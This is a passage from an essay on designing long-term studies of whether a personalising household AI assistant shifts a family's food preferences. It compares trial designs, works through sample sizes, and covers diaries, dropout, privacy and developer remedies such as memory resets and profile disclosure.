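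A trial with a non-personalising comparison group gives every family an assistant, but some get one that doesn't adapt to them. Online companies already run similar trials of their recommendations. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one in which 95 per cent of customers of the furniture retailer Wayfair saw its usual recommendations and the other 5 per cent saw popular products. In another, with about 900,000 Spotify subscribers, some people got podcast recommendations based on their listening and others got the most popular podcasts. These trials measured what people clicked on, bought or played, which is weak evidence of what they wanted.

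Kirk and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving only some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without this ability, but memory had little effect on most of what the researchers measured. This result is mildly reassuring about memory, although a month of five-to-ten-minute chats is a weak test of a profile that grows for years. A comparison of this kind also misses effects that both versions share, such as both groups no longer asking for Shirley Collins because neither version can recognise her name.

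Temporary withdrawal means taking the assistant away for a few weeks. If Ellen goes straight back to cooking from her mother's notebook, her taste for slow dishes has survived. If she doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because she may just be out of practice.

Withdrawing an assistant can also fail to reveal its effects if they persist after it is gone. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching chronological-feed users to the algorithm shifted their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

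The researchers think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed themselves before the experiment may also have been easier to influence. Still, a test that only switched the algorithm off would have missed its effect.

Random widening of options adds suggestions that the assistant would not otherwise have made. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* offers a model for this.

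The 2025 paper describes an experiment in which Netflix divided users into groups of about a million. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from other categories. A household assistant could offer one slow dish on randomly chosen evenings, with instructions as clear as those for a stir-fry. If Ellen accepts it as often as she once cooked such dishes, the assistant's narrow suggestions are a better explanation for her log than a change of taste.

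Widening the options also changes the system being tested. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a video platform that showed a random group of users clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The clips ran between one and five in the morning. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

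The researchers conclude that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and that it adjusted their feeds after learning this from the campaign. Some people may also have come to like celebrities more by seeing more of them. Either way, a researcher who widens a family's options should stop the assistant from learning from the results until the test is over.

The remaining test is to have people choose away from the device. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that when researchers can't observe preferences directly, they can compare what people do in a fixed decision context. For example, a researcher could visit the Marshes and privately ask each of them to choose one of the same eight meal kits, to be delivered free the next week. The choices wouldn't depend on how well a machine understood anyone, everyone would have the same options, and the researcher would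 know who was choosing. Shi and colleagues caution that a choice made straight after a conversation may reflect only that conversation, so the visit shouldn't follow an evening of the assistant's suggestions.

The table shows what each test can separate when researchers use it alone.

| Test | Expression change | Narrowed options | Changed membership | Preference change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed introduction | No | No | Balanced between groups on average | Not without a separate measure of wants |
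| Non-personalising group | Only removes what both versions cause | No | Balanced between groups on average | Not without a separate measure of wants |
| Temporary withdrawal | Partly, if old habits return | Partly, if old options are still available | Only with a comparison group | Suggestive if new habits persist |
| Randomly widened options | No | Yes, for the options added | Balanced between groups on average | Suggestive if people refuse what they used to choose |
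| Choices away from the device | Yes | Yes, if everyone gets the same list | Yes, if each person chooses alone | Detects a change but not its cause |

No single test is enough. The best design would randomly assign households to the assistant or the chosen baseline, and have everyone make choices away from the device before it arrives and again a year or more later. Random assignment would show whether the assistant caused any change, and the choices made away from the device would show whether people's preferences had changed or only their requests.

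### How many households a trial needs

Suppose 25 per cent of people without an assistant would choose a quick meal kit over a slow one, and researchers want to detect a rise to 30 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the assistant has no effect, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

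*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 and 80 per cent requirements. With *p*₁ = 0.25 and *p*₂ = 0.30, each group needs about 1,250 people.

This assumes that everyone's answers are independent, but people in the same household influence one another. If three members of each household take part and their answers have a correlation of 0.3, the researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.6. They then need about 2,000 people (670 households) in each group, or 1,340 households in total.

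Families who never use the assistant further increase the number of households the study needs. In the X experiment, about 85 per cent of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. If 15 per cent of families with an assistant never use it, the average rise shrinks from 5 points to 4.25, and each group needs more than 900 households. Asking everyone the same question at the start would reduce the original 670 to roughly 430 if the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.6.

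Small shifts are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 25 to 26 per cent would take about 30,000 people per group, or 16,000 households after the same correction for shared kitchens. Only a large company could easily run that trial. Even then, the trial would show the average effect across families, not whether the Marshes had changed.

### Combining diaries, visits and logs

A trial can show that preferences shifted without showing how. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of studying people who use AI for a long time. Controlled trials can isolate causes but typically last only weeks. Records of ordinary use are more natural, but they mix the AI's effects with those of everything else in a person's life. A long household study could combine the two methods to make up for some of the weaknesses of each.

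Two small studies show how to connect the different kinds of record. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one Italian adult with Down syndrome. The researchers timestamped each observation to match it to Alexa's log and audio, and a caregiver described changes in the person's routines. The researchers also separated exchanges the person started from those Alexa started. For the Marshes, that would distinguish a stir-fry Ellen asked for from one she accepted when the assistant suggested it.

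*ELLA* (2026) tested a storytelling robot in children's homes for eight days. Parents filled in a short diary every day, even when nobody had used the robot, noting who started each session, who was present and how the child seemed to feel. The robot recorded the sessions. The researchers tested the children's vocabulary before and after, so they could measure learning separately from how much each child used the robot.

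A three-year study could begin a month before the assistant arrives. Researchers would visit the home, ask family members to make a set of choices in private, and have them keep diaries for a week. After it arrives, the assistant would log its suggestions and the family's responses. Family members would keep a diary for one week in each season, and the researchers would return every year to look round the kitchen and have them make the same choices again.

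Suppose Ellen's log shows that slow dishes have fallen from four evenings in ten to one in ten, and her diary mentions two evenings when she wanted a casserole but couldn't face explaining it to the assistant. The notebook is still beside the cooker, and she picks a slow meal kit when the researcher offers one. This evidence would point to expression change. If she had picked the stir-fry kit and given the notebook to a cousin, preference change would be more likely, and the comparison families would help show whether the assistant had caused it.

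*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists practical problems for such a study: early excitement that wears off, software updates and the burden of frequent questions. An update halfway through could look like a change in the family, so both groups should receive it on the same day, or the researchers should at least record when each group received it.

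### Dropout, observation and privacy

Uneven dropout could also bias a household study. It may have inflated the result of the month-long trial by Shi and colleagues. In the X experiment, 22.7 per cent of people asked to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9 per cent of those who could keep the feed they had.

Kalra deals with unequal dropout using Lee bounds, a method that removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share of their members. One calculation removes the people who raise the result most, and a second removes those who lower it most. With the dropout rates from X, a figure of 25 per cent in the group with less dropout could become anything from about 23.3 to 25.6 per cent, a range that matters when the effect is only 5 points. A better remedy is to keep offering meal kits to families who have unplugged the assistant, since the test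 doesn't depend on the device.

Observation can also change people. Mitchell and colleagues warn that participants may talk to a chatbot differently when they know they are being recorded. A nightly diary question about whether Ellen wanted a slow dish may also remind her of the notebook. If both groups keep the same diary, much of this effect cancels out. Researchers could check for any remaining effect by having some families, chosen at random, make only the first and last sets of choices.

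The records could also do harm. If Dev saw a log of Ellen's late-night conversations about her mother, he would learn something she has not told him, so researchers shouldn't show one person's answers to another. Microphones also pick up visitors who never agreed to take part. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly during a study. This is especially important for Josie, who will understand the question better at eleven than at eight. They also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random errors to data before it leaves a device, so that nobody can be sure what any one person did. This works well for averages over many homes but makes it harder to follow one family closely.

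Companies hold most of the logs. Researchers can get access through a partnership, as Kalra did under an agreement with the platform that placed no restrictions on publishing the results. But a company can refuse, or allow only studies whose results it expects to like.

Outside researchers can sometimes run experiments without a company's permission. Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs without X's cooperation by paying people to use a setting that X already offered. Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their feeds. Researchers could pay families to clear an assistant's memory every month, if the assistant has that option, and ask them to donate their request histories. Those histories would be of limited use if they left out the suggestions that the family turned down.

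### What a developer could do about a warning

Suppose a trial finds that quick dinners have gained 5 points in the private choices of families with the assistant. This would justify investigating but wouldn't prove harm, since people can come to like quick dinners for good reasons. A developer could still act while investigating.

Resetting the assistant's memory would remove mistaken entries and stop old habits from determining tonight's suggestions. It would also erase useful corrections, so allergies and safety rules should stay. A reset wouldn't change the underlying model or the family, so if the Marshes keep accepting stir-fries out of habit, the assistant will rebuild much the same profile within weeks.

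Showing people their profile may be more useful. The assistant might tell Ellen that it has recorded a preference for quick dinners, based on 140 acceptances, and that it has suggested only six slow dishes since March. She can then correct the entry or see that it is based on very little evidence. People tend to agree with what they are shown, so the assistant should ask how often she would like a slow dish before showing its own estimate. Each person should see only their own profile.

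The developer could also permanently reserve a small share of suggestions for things the assistant wouldn't normally propose. The platform in Kalra's study already includes some random posts in its usual feeds. The share should stay small because people used the platform much less when all posts were random. Even one dinner in ten would give Ellen regular chances to show that she still likes casseroles, and give engineers better data than a log of only stir-fries.

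Finally, developers could stop training on the affected signal. If users' acceptances of the assistant's dinner suggestions are suspect, developers can leave them out and rely more on unprompted requests and private choices. They may also have to return to an earlier version of the model, because leaving out new data doesn't undo what the model has already learned. If immediate ratings are the problem, they could ask again later. Kirk and colleagues found that people's early ratings overstated how engaging they would find a warm chatbot after a month.

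Pausing the training and showing people their profiles carry little risk, so a developer could do both at once for everyone. It should first try memory resets and wider options in a random half of the affected homes. Otherwise, if the Marshes started eating casseroles again, nobody could tell whether the cause was the change or Kit's departure for university, after which the family no longer had to plan around his training schedule.
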